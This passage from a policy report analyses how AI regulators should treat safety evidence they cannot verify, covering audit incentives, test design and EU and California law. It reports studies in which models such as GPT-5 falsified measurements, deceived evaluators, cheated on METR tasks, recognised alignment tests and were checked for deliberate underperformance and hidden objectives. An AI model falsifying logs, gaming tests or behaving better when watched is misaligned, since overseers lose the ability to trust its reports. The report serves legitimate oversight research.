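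OpenAI's older model o3 almost never falsified the measurements in this test, but it acted deceptively about twice as often as GPT-5 across all 24 of Apollo's test environments. A "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, which lacks the usual safety training, falsified the measurements in 93% of runs even with the mild goal.

These rates resemble *m*, the probability that a source reports a pass whatever the test showed. In the running example, a system with a reported pass has a 91% chance of being safe when *m* is 0.03 and an 86% chance when *m* is 0.21. When *m* is 0.93, the chance is 71%, barely above the 70% that the regulator would assume without a report. One sentence in a model's instructions can therefore change how much a regulator should trust its logs, and a regulator that sees only the logs wouldn't know about that sentence.

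The exact figures may not carry over to real use. GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of Apollo's samples, and recognised that its alignment was being tested in 14%. Apollo first reported that the model deceived less often when it recognised such a test, but withdrew that conclusion after improving its analysis. The pattern came from differences between test environments and mostly disappeared within each one. Apollo still can't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

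A model can also create false evidence by cheating on a task, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, if a careless evaluator records the attempt as a success. Regulators can reduce both risks by taking readings directly from the instrument or the server, so the agent never handles them. Where that isn't possible, they should ask for the agent's instructions along with its logs.

### Honest error, model behaviour and intent

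Suppose a regulator finds a wrong reading in a log of refrigerator temperatures. A sensor may have failed, an AI agent may have invented the reading, or a manager may have ordered someone to change it. The log could look the same in each case.

*Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a paper on trials of spinal treatments, argues that readers can find errors and impossible values in published data but that only an investigation can establish whether fraud caused them. It adds that the cause matters little to readers, who mainly want to know whether the study is reliable. Similarly, a regulator can exclude the temperature log before it knows what went wrong.

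The reason evidence is false affects how far the regulator should trust the developer's other evidence. A broken sensor casts doubt on its other readings. An agent that invents readings casts doubt on every log it wrote, and a manager who orders falsification casts doubt on everything the company submitted. The editors of *Anaesthesia* made similar distinctions. They published two trials in which Carlisle had found false data, after the authors corrected errors that the editors judged minor and unintentional. In another case, the authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Even if that was true, they had submitted the paper without noticing.

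A developer whose agent falsifies logs may likewise have wanted accurate ones. Someone who tells an agent that nothing matters except its goal may only be trying to keep it focused. Even without finding fraud, the regulator can still hold the developer responsible for letting an agent keep its own records without checks. If the developer saw that the logs were false and left the instruction in place, intent would be much easier to infer.

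### Planting evidence of danger

A company can also manipulate evidence about someone else's system. It may profit from delaying a competitor's release, and this is easier if the regulator suspends systems over unverified alarms. Such a rule is a permissive default because it accepts evidence of danger without verification.

A rival can make a safe model look dangerous without forging anything. Suppose the model gives a harmful response to 1 prompt in 10,000. A rival that sends it 50,000 prompts has a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful response, and can submit only that transcript. This is selective reporting, like showing one pass out of five tests, and the regulator can counter it the same way, by asking how many prompts the rival sent.

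The design of a test can also produce bad results. Souly and colleagues used an AI model to run their simulations and told it that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment. This model sometimes rewrote a harmless task so that the tested model would object. For instance, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to do students' homework, and the tested models sometimes refused to help. When the researchers toned down the instructions in some tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the early version of Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

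The researchers also used an automated grader to look for sabotage. It flagged a small share of the runs. People reviewed some of these and judged every one a false alarm, mainly because the model had given reasonable grounds for doing the task in a less than ideal way. The errors were unintentional, and the researchers reported them openly, but a rival with the same data could have published the grader's results and left out the review.

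Planted evidence is often easier to check than a developer's own claims. If someone submits an invented conversation with a model, the developer can search its logs and show that the conversation never took place. Its denial will be more convincing if an outside party holds cryptographic fingerprints of those logs, so even an honest developer has a reason to keep records it can't edit. If anyone can download and run the model, the developer has no such logs, but the regulator can run the same prompts on the released version to check whether whoever submitted the evidence altered their copy.

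A rival may benefit from a false complaint even if the regulator finds nothing, because an inquiry takes time. If every inquiry suspends the release, a series of false complaints could delay a safe system for months. The regulator could reserve suspension for complaints about severe harm and set a deadline for resolving each one. It could also require complainants who ran their own tests to submit all of them and disclose any commercial interest. An employee who reports a danger shouldn't have to submit every test, because the employer usually has the records.

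## How an announced rule changes what developers submit

When a regulator publishes its rule, developers can work out which kinds of manipulation would benefit them. This report has so far treated *m*, the probability that a developer would report a pass whatever the test showed, as a fixed number. In practice, *m* depends partly on the rule, because a developer gains nothing by faking a report that the regulator will ignore.

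### The defaults when honesty is fixed

In the running example, with 700 safe systems and 300 unsafe ones, the 80% threshold for approval treats a wrongful approval as four times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A simple score for each default is therefore one point for every safe system approved, minus four for every unsafe one. With no evidence except developers' reports, the average results are:

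| *m* | Accepting every report | Discounting | Rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 665 safe, 60 unsafe (425 points) | Same as accepting | None approved (0 points) |
| 0.25 | 674 safe, 120 unsafe (194 points) | Same as accepting | None approved (0 points) |
| 0.5 | 682.5 safe, 180 unsafe (−37.5 points) | None approved (0 points) | None approved (0 points) |
| 1 | 700 safe, 300 unsafe (−500 points) | None approved (0 points) | None approved (0 points) |

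Discounting gives the same results as acceptance until *m* reaches about 0.46 and approves nothing after that, so it never scores worse than either alternative. Under local discretion, the result depends on the assessors. If half of them accept every report and half ignore every report, the regulator approves about 341 safe systems and 90 unsafe ones at *m* = 0.5.

Discounting looks best here because the regulator knows *m*, and *m* stays the same whatever the regulator does.

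### When developers respond

Suppose instead that faking a pass costs a developer 30% of what approval is worth, including the work of fabricating records and the risk that an employee reports it. If the regulator accepts every report, every developer whose system failed gains by faking a pass, so *m* rises to 1 and the regulator approves all 300 unsafe systems.

A regulator that discounts reports will notice the extra false passes and stop approving anything once *m* is above 0.46. Faking then becomes pointless, so *m* falls, reports become credible again, and the regulator resumes approvals. If this cycle settles, *m* will be about 0.46 and the regulator will approve 30% of reported passes, the rate at which developers gain nothing on balance by faking. It will then approve about 204 safe systems and 51 unsafe ones, for a score of 0. A discount that keeps up with developers' behaviour therefore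 does no better than rejection.

The regulator can do better by promising a smaller reward for a reported pass. It could announce that a reported pass allows a developer to serve slightly under 30% of its potential customers, and never more. Developers would then lose more than they gained by faking a pass, so all 725 reported passes would be genuine. If benefits and harms are proportional to the number of customers, the score is about 127 points. The regulator gets this result by under-rewarding honest reports, since each system with a reported pass is now 92% likely to be safe, which would justify a full release.

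### Committing to use data less

Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, applied to safety reports, a regulator rates each developer by multiplying its submitted score by a weight and adding a constant. The regulator wants the rating to match the score an honest test would give. Developers want high ratings, so they exaggerate more when the weight is higher. Some are better at exaggerating than others, and the regulator can't tell which.

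In the paper's worked example, honest scores and the ability to exaggerate vary equally and are uncorrelated. Its formulas give these average squared errors:

| Weight on the submitted score | Error because exaggeration hides the honest score | Error from not making the best use of the data | Total error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (face value) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
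| 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0 (ignore the score) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If developers never exaggerated, a regulator would be right to give their reported scores a weight of 1, taking them at face value. Once developers do exaggerate, a weight of 1 is as bad as ignoring the scores. A regulator that keeps adjusting the weight to fit the latest reports may settle at 0.68, the weight that fits the reports developers submit in response to it. A regulator that commits to 0.59 instead has about 9% less error, because developers exaggerate less, which more than makes up for underusing the data.

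In this model, setting the weight slightly below 0.68 always helps. At 0.68, the regulator is already making the best use of the data, so a slightly lower weight does almost no harm, while the drop in exaggeration brings an immediate benefit. When honest scores and the ability to exaggerate are uncorrelated, the best weight is at most about 21% below the one the regulator would reach by repeated adjustment. This result supports discounting the evidence somewhat more, but not rejecting it.

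The model assumes that developers exaggerate by different amounts. If they all exaggerated by the same amount, the regulator could subtract it and lose nothing. The model also treats exaggeration as pure waste. If developers raised their scores partly by making systems safer, the regulator might want to give the scores more weight to encourage this.

Developers who cut corners on safety may also be more willing to exaggerate, much as Frankel and Kartik suggest that sellers who buy fake reviews may tend to have worse products. Committing to a rule can then be far more valuable. In an extreme case, a decision-maker who would otherwise have almost no useful information becomes nearly perfectly accurate. But if exaggeration is mild, the best weight can be above 1, because developers of worse systems exaggerate more and their submitted scores therefore understate the real gaps between systems.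 Even then, the best weight is below the one that repeated adjustment would reach.

### Why the commitment is hard to keep

Once developers believe that the weight will be 0.59, they exaggerate less, and their reports become good enough to justify a weight of 0.74. A conscientious assessor who is free to choose the weight would then want to use 0.74. If developers expect that, they exaggerate more, and the weight ends up at 0.68 again. Giving assessors discretion can therefore lose the benefit of commitment, even if every assessor weighs the evidence perfectly.

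Competition makes commitment even harder. Frankel and Kartik give the example of colleges using test scores to choose students. A single college that underuses the scores makes worse choices, but it has little influence on how applicants prepare, so it gets almost none of the benefit. Competing certifiers, or small countries that regulate the same global AI companies, would be in a similar position. They would have to agree on a common discount, and each would be tempted to depart from it.

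A regulator can make its promise more credible by writing the discount into a binding rule before any reports arrive. It would still have to defend restricting a system it believes is 92% likely to be safe. It could explain that reports are this reliable only because the restriction removes the reason to fake them, but a developer that reported honestly may find this unconvincing.

### Setting the pass mark above the real standard

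A regulator can also change the test itself. In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) study a regulator that announces a test and a developer that can secretly falsify the test's inputs. Falsification costs more the further it departs from the truth.

Suppose the regulator wants to approve systems with a true safety score of at least 80 out of 100. Developers can exaggerate their scores, but each extra point costs them 10% of what approval is worth. If the pass mark is 80, a developer whose system has a true score of 75 will add 5 points, because that costs half of what approval is worth. If the pass mark is 90, the same developer would have to add 15 points, which costs more than approval is worth. A system with a true score of 80 or more needs at most 10 extra points, which cost no more than approval is worth, so its developer can still reach 90. The regulator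 then approves exactly the systems with true scores of at least 80, although the developers of those between 80 and 90 have exaggerated.

The method works less well when exaggeration is cheaper. Suppose that true scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100, and that the benefit or harm of approving a system is proportional to its distance from 80. The best the regulator can do is:

| Cost of each exaggerated point, as a share of approval's value | Chance of approval for systems at 80 or above | Chance of approval for systems below 80 |
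| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 4% | 100% | Nearly 20% just below 80, falling to 0% at 75 |
| 1% | 40% | Nearly 20% just below 80, falling to 0% at 60 |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If each point of exaggeration costs 4% of what approval is worth, a developer whose system scores 79 could claim 100 at a cost of 84%. It would gain the remaining 16%, so the regulator has to give it a 16% chance of approval for reporting 79 honestly. At 1% per point, the regulator also has to refuse most of the good systems at random, because otherwise developers of very bad ones would claim 100. If exaggeration is free and nobody can detect it, the test provides no information. The regulator then has to judge every system by the average score of 75, so it refuses them all.

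Few safety regulators could defend approving a substandard system by lottery, especially if it might cause a catastrophe. Relying on good developers to exaggerate is also a problem, because a scrupulous developer with a system at 85 would fail, and false records could mislead anyone who later investigated an accident. Developers that do exaggerate can also lose much of the benefit. In one of Perez-Richet and Skreta's illustrations, falsification costs can take more than half of what developers would have gained if nobody could falsify. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that rules under which nobody gains by falsifying avoid both these costs and the harm that falsification does to others.

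A better justification for a higher pass mark is that a real developer whose system has a true score of 85 may be able to improve it to 90. The model leaves this out because it treats the true score as fixed. When developers can improve their systems, the higher mark works as an ordinary safety margin.

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a regulator that can see how much developers falsify. In a version with only two kinds of system, the best test gives the regulator at least half the value of full information, even when falsification is free. The test has a range of passing grades, and the regulator requires a higher one for approval when it sees more falsification. If the regulator can commit to refusing every application in which it detects falsification, it does as well as it would with full information. These results assume perfect detection, which would require the regulator to examine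 every file.

### Random checks

Checking a random sample is cheaper, and it can deter false reports without a large discount. Suppose a developer's system has failed its test. An honest report gains the developer nothing. A false report gains approval, worth *G*, if nobody checks it. If the regulator does check, it always detects the falsehood, and the developer loses the approval and pays a penalty *F*. When the regulator checks a share *q* of reports, the developer can expect a false report to bring:

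(1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*

A developer no longer expects to gain from falsely reporting a pass once *q*, the share of reported passes the regulator checks, reaches *G* / (*G* + *F*), where *G* is the value of approval and *F* is the penalty. If the penalty is four times the value of approval, the regulator has to check 20% of reported passes.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a similar condition that allows for imperfect checks. The developer cares about the overall probability of being caught, which is the chance of a check multiplied by the chance that the check finds the falsehood. The required share of checks is:

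| Penalty | Checks find every false report | Checks find half | Checks find 1 in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | Impossible | Impossible |
| *G* | 50% | 100% | Impossible |
| 4*G* | 20% | 40% | Impossible |
| 9*G* | 10% | 20% | 100% |

The required share is higher if faking a report costs less than preparing an honest one. This follows from the paper's payoff formulas, although its final inequality mistakenly swaps the two costs. If faking saves a developer testing costs worth 10% of *G*, the 20% figure rises to 22%.

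In the running example, if nobody lies, the regulator checks 145 of the 725 reported passes and accepts the rest. It approves 665 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones, the same as with perfectly honest developers, but must pay for the checks. It doesn't need to check reported failures, since developers have no reason to invent them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) uses a model where the audit probability likewise depends on what a developer reports.

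A fixed budget can undermine the scheme. Suppose the regulator can afford 145 checks. If every developer whose system failed lies, the regulator receives 1,000 reported passes and can check only 14.5% of them. At that rate, these developers do better by lying than by reporting the failure, so each has reason to lie if it expects the others to. A budget for 200 checks would prevent this, because the regulator could check 20% of the reported passes even if every developer claimed one.

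The regulator also has to keep checking even when it finds no false reports. Suppose a check costs $20,000 and catching a false report is worth $200,000. If the regulator checks only when the expected benefit covers the cost, it will stop whenever fewer than 10% of reports are false, and developers will again gain by lying. A larger penalty lets the regulator do fewer checks but doesn't change the 10% threshold. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) summarises laboratory experiments that partly support it. Higher penalties reduced inspections, but they also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts. A regulator can avoid the problem by fixing in advance the share of reports it will check and publishing how many checks it carried out.

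Checks should examine the original records. If inspectors repeated the test instead, about 33 of the 665 safe systems that genuinely passed and 48 of the 60 unsafe ones would fail the second time. The regulator would learn something useful about those 81 systems, but it would be wrong to punish their developers for lying, because the original passes were real.

Random checks can't deter false claims that inspectors have no way to verify. If inspectors can't tell whether a model has a hidden objective, they can't catch a developer who falsely says it has none, however many files they check, and a larger penalty won't change that. The developer may also sincerely believe the false claim. The regulator can still check the developer's account of its testing and penalise any lies in it.

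### The burden on small developers

A penalty of four times the value of approval is hard to impose on some companies. If approval is worth $400,000 to a small developer, the penalty is $1.6 million. A developer with only $400,000 can't pay more than that, so the penalty *F* only equals the value of approval *G*, and the regulator has to check half of such reports. For very large companies, the law may limit the penalty. If approval is worth $10 billion and the law caps penalties at $1 billion, the regulator has to check 10/11 of reports, or about 91%. It could then check every frontier model, since there are few of them.

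Rejecting unverified reports makes developers pay for verification. Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its system is safe, so it expects a 72.5% chance of passing a $100,000 test. If the regulator accepts honest reports without verification, testing is worthwhile when approval is worth more than about $138,000. If the developer must also pay $300,000 to have a pass verified, that threshold rises to about $438,000. Developers for whom approval is worth an amount between these thresholds would no longer test, including those with safe systems. The $300,000 is Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for an audit of a frontier company, and verifying a small developer's test might cost much less. If the regulator instead paid for random checks at the same price, checking 20% of reports would cost an average of $60,000 per report submitted.

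*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that high compliance costs may keep companies that modify existing models from entering the market, or force them to leave. It also warns that some may ignore the rules if they think enforcement is unlikely. A strict evidence rule without inspections could therefore favour companies that disobey it.

Regulators have an alternative to exempting small companies, because much of the evidence about a modified model comes from the company that built the original. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model the relationship between the creators of general-purpose AI and the specialists who adapt it in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They find that weak safety rules can backfire if they apply only to the specialists, but that suitable standards for both groups can make systems safer and better than no regulation would. A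 regulator could apply this to evidence by having the original developer supply verified test results for smaller companies to reuse, so they only have to test their own changes.

### Avoiding or weakening the test

A developer that never runs the test has no bad result to disclose or lie about. Skipping the test is attractive if the regulator would approve the system anyway. In the earlier variation where 860 of 1,000 systems are safe, for example, the regulator approves a system with no report but not one known to have failed, so a developer that must disclose whatever it finds can only lose by testing. Heavy penalties for false reports don't prevent this, because a developer that files no report hasn't lied.

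Companies avoid keeping written records of danger for a similar reason. Casper and colleagues would require records that outsiders can examine. The public and the courts could then judge how well companies had managed risks, which would also give companies a reason to manage them well. The equivalent for tests is to make a completed test a condition of approval and to penalise a developer for skipping it, but not for honestly reporting a failure.

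Developers could still run the test badly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several ways, such as making little effort to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, or giving outside testers a weaker version of the model. Suppose a half-hearted test passes 60% of unsafe systems instead of 20%. A genuine pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6, which leaves a 79% chance that the system is safe, just below the threshold for approval. An inspector would find nothing false in the records. The announced rule must therefore also specify a minimum effort, such as the number of hours testers spend trying to get dangerous behaviour out of the model. Inspectors must then check that the developer met it.

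## Which defaults current AI laws and audits contain

A regulator can demand a minimum effort or inspect a developer's records only if the law gives it the power. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States give regulators some of these powers. These laws cover lying and refusing access in some detail, but have much less on evidence that nobody managed to check.

When a law doesn't say how to treat evidence the regulator can't verify, the default depends on whether developers need permission to release a system. If they do, a system stays off the market when its report fails to convince the regulator. If they don't, the regulator has to find a reason to act, and until it does, an unverifiable report has the same effect as a verified one. Most current rules for the most capable models don't require permission, so their default is permissive.

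### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval, but it gives the European Commission power to investigate them. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to help, with access that can extend to source code.

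Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing information or access, or for intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If a developer is asked for its test results and reports one pass but leaves out four failures, it has broken the rule because its answer is incomplete, even if the record of the pass is genuine.

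The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it couldn't use them in spring 2026, when it was still trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Act is therefore fairly strict about withheld evidence, but it has no equivalent rule for evidence that no one can obtain. Under Article 93, the Commission can require extra safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. An evaluation that can't establish whether a model has a hidden objective will seldom raise such a concern. The Commission could argue instead that the developer hadn't assessed the risk properly, but the Act doesn't specify how much weight to give an inconclusive test.

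The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to a written default. Developers sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. When signatories decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable, they must leave a safety margin for the limits of their own assessments, such as the chance that testing didn't reveal everything the model can do. They normally also need independent outside evaluators. If they search early and still can't find qualified ones, they must account for the added uncertainty.

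This amounts to discounting the evidence without specifying a number. But the developer applies the discount to its own evidence, so if it is keen to release a model, it can choose a small discount.

The Act treats high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, differently. Developers will assess most of these systems themselves, but some will need a certificate from an outside body. If the certifier isn't satisfied with the developer's tests, Annex VII requires it to carry out adequate tests itself. It can refuse the certificate, so the developer has to persuade it. The certifier has local discretion over how far to rely on a result it can't reproduce. The first of these duties won't apply until December 2027.

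### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of their new models. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general enforces the law's civil penalty.

SB 53 makes an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer announces that its model has no hidden objective because the model passed every test the company could think of, and the statement later turns out to be false, the developer may well have a defence. It would not have one if it had seen the model fail and announced a pass. The law therefore penalizes lying, but it does not settle how much weight to give a sincere claim that nobody can check.

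The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, and the law's strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The calculation for random checks assumed that a developer caught lying would lose its approval as well as pay a penalty, but SB 53 doesn't require approval. If a release is worth $50 million and one false statement brings a $1 million penalty, the developer comes out $49 million ahead even if the state catches the lie.

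Lawsuits and bad publicity may deter developers more than the penalty does. In November 2026, for instance, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. EU fines are much larger than the penalty. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests, along with assessments of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. State officials can read these documents, but other researchers can't request them to check for mistakes.

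### California's laws on AI auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for expert auditors. AB 1405 requires auditors to register if they assess whether a company's controls satisfy state law. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

The first law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), deals with dishonest verifiers but has no rule for an honest verifier who can't establish whether a developer's claim is true. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write procedures for suspending verifiers or removing their status, and to consider material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and poor documentation. An earlier version, described in another California Assembly analysis, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety, but the final law doesn't.

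AB 1405 goes a little further. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, each audit report must describe the audit's limitations, along with its scope, results and supporting documentation. An auditor who couldn't examine half the logs should say so. But the law attaches no consequence to a limitation. It requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), so regulators and customers may never see the limitations.

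An audit's stated limitations could matter in court. Under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. An auditor might confirm that a developer ran all its planned tests but be unable to verify the results of the most important one. The developer might then offer the audit as proof of care. A judge who saw only the certificate would probably give it too much weight, because the limitations are what show which question the auditor left open.

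Many claims these audits cover are easier to verify than the absence of a hidden objective. For example, an auditor with good access can usually find out whether a company followed its own safety framework, mostly from records and interviews. But readers may take a clean audit of a company's procedures as evidence about the model.

The two laws will take effect gradually. SB 813 applies from 1 January 2027, according to a press release from its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. An executive order by Governor Gavin Newsom moved the deadline for the verifiers' criteria to May 2027. Unregistered auditors can keep working until 2029.

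### Other states and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53. Large developers must publish safety information and report incidents, and the attorney general can seek penalties for false statements. Neither law requires the state to verify a developer's evidence before the developer releases a model.

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law also contains rules on access, retention and publication, so the public should learn more about these audits than about California's. The article doesn't mention a rule for evidence that an auditor still can't verify after being given access. If the law has no such rule, each auditor will have to decide how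 to treat that evidence.

The White House accord is the weakest of these arrangements. Six technology companies signed it in September 2026, and the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and courts can't enforce it. A company that misled its auditor would break its promise under the accord, and the deception might also violate a law.

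| Regime | Status in December 2026 | False or withheld evidence | Default for evidence nobody can verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Commission can fine since August 2026 | Large fines; power to evaluate models | Permissive, unless the Commission has grounds to act; code signatories discount their own evidence |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | First duties apply from December 2027 | Fines for misleading authorities or certifiers | Discretion of the certifier, or of the developer where it assesses itself |
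| California SB 53 | In force | Small penalties for false statements; no power to test models | Permissive |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verifier criteria due May 2027; registration compulsory from 2029 | Auditors can lose their status or registration | Auditor's discretion, with a duty to describe limitations |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Penalties for false statements | Permissive |
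| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Rules on access for audits | Probably the auditor's discretion |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026; voluntary | No penalty under the accord | Left to companies and their auditors |

The classifications in the last column are inferences from how each regime works. None of these laws uses the word "default" for this purpose, and a regulator could adopt a stricter practice under most of them.

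### California's November recommendations

Newsom's executive order also asked for advice on whether outside evaluators should work inside AI companies and verify their safety reports. The Government Operations Agency published its proposals in November 2026, after consulting four experts and the state's emergency office. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. The state would set minimum standards, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification while they train, develop and deploy their models. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit how far companies use AI to design more powerful AI.

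CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that California would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. The state would consider having officials assign evaluations, so that companies no longer choose who examines them. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

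One proposal comes close to a rejection rule by putting the burden of proof on developers of large systems. They would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency, and a written assurance wouldn't be enough. A strict rule is sensible here because a developer can carry out a shutdown drill in front of an inspector, though the model might behave differently in a real emergency.

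The published summaries contain no equivalent rule for claims that no drill can test. Mandatory verification would expose much more withheld evidence, but someone would still have to decide whether a company had passed when some of the evidence remained inaccessible.

Eight days before the governor's announcement, Carnegie published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide by Scott Singer and colleagues to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. It describes an evidence dilemma in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons behind them, and government bodies check what the companies claim.

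The two documents overlap a good deal. The Carnegie report also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation, get enough information about serious incidents and respond to AI that automates AI research. The main difference is that SB 53 leaves safety practices largely to the companies, while the November recommendations would have the state set a baseline.

"Trust but verify" works well if verification eventually succeeds, but it is also ambiguous about what to do when evidence can't be verified. A regulator could keep trusting the company, which is a permissive default, or treat its trust as provisional and withdraw it. In practice, SB 53 has the permissive default, because the model is already on the market.

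Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of the November proposals had become law by early December. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to follow through.

### What developers and evaluators would put in a report

Private proposals specify what an evaluator should disclose in more detail than the laws do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that every report state which claim the test was meant to support and how the evaluators checked that the result was valid. It says evaluators should look for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance.

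OpenAI gives examples of how much these checks can change a result. Excluding successes achieved by cheating lowered METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. In a UK test of hacking ability, raising the model's token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved its performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at 100 million. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a score as a lower bound. A regulator that treated it as the model's full ability would underestimate the danger.

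Evidence can also be hard to interpret even with full access. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose by telling it that it might be retrained or kept from release if it scored high. The model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a comparison condition. OpenAI thinks readers should see both findings. That is better than reporting only the reassuring one, but each reader must still decide how much the model's suspicion weakens the evidence from its correct answers.

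The playbook has two large gaps. Many of the details it asks for raise security or confidentiality concerns, so companies could withhold them. It also doesn't try to settle how outsiders should test for misalignment, the area where evidence is most often unavailable to them.

Evaluators have concentrated on their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest (described in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Companies should also admit several groups, with the same access as their own safety staff. This would help with disputed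 judgements, since a regulator could see whether the groups reached different conclusions from the same records.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 is less directly relevant to safety evidence that regulators can't verify. It sets requirements for firms that certify a company's system for managing AI. The certificate is evidence about how the company organises its work, and a regulator shouldn't read it as a finding that a particular model is safe.

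### Who controls publication

An evaluator's warning about unverified evidence is useful only if someone outside the company can read it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

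Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. That goes too far, because detailed instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards could help an attacker. But his worry is reasonable for redactions of "proprietary" information, a term that could cover most of what an evaluator sees. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial, whatever the stated criteria.

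Redactions can also hide why evidence is unverified. If an evaluator writes that a company refused to show her its internal messages, and the company removes that statement, readers can't tell whether the company withheld the evidence or the evidence was unavailable, so they can't judge whether to draw an adverse inference.

An opinion column in the Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to leave out when disclosure could cause harm. The evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and the existence of any serious disagreement would stay on record. SB 813 already includes part of this proposal. Verifiers who redact the annual reports they send to the state must keep the full text for five years, and any published version must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reason for them allows. But those reports cover the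 verifiers' methods and funding, not their findings about a developer. Extending this rule to audit reports would be a modest change.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the programme that followed in November was narrower, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, the founder of Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

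OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It may well do so, but an employee can't easily report a problem privately if the company has to join the conversation, and an evaluator in a voluntary programme can't insist on a private one.

Chiodo wants auditors to have access to staff, because a million documents are no use without someone to explain them. But he also fears that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will become reluctant to criticise them. A legal duty to report what auditors couldn't verify would help a little, because they could point to the duty and seem less unfriendly.

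### Flexible law or a written default

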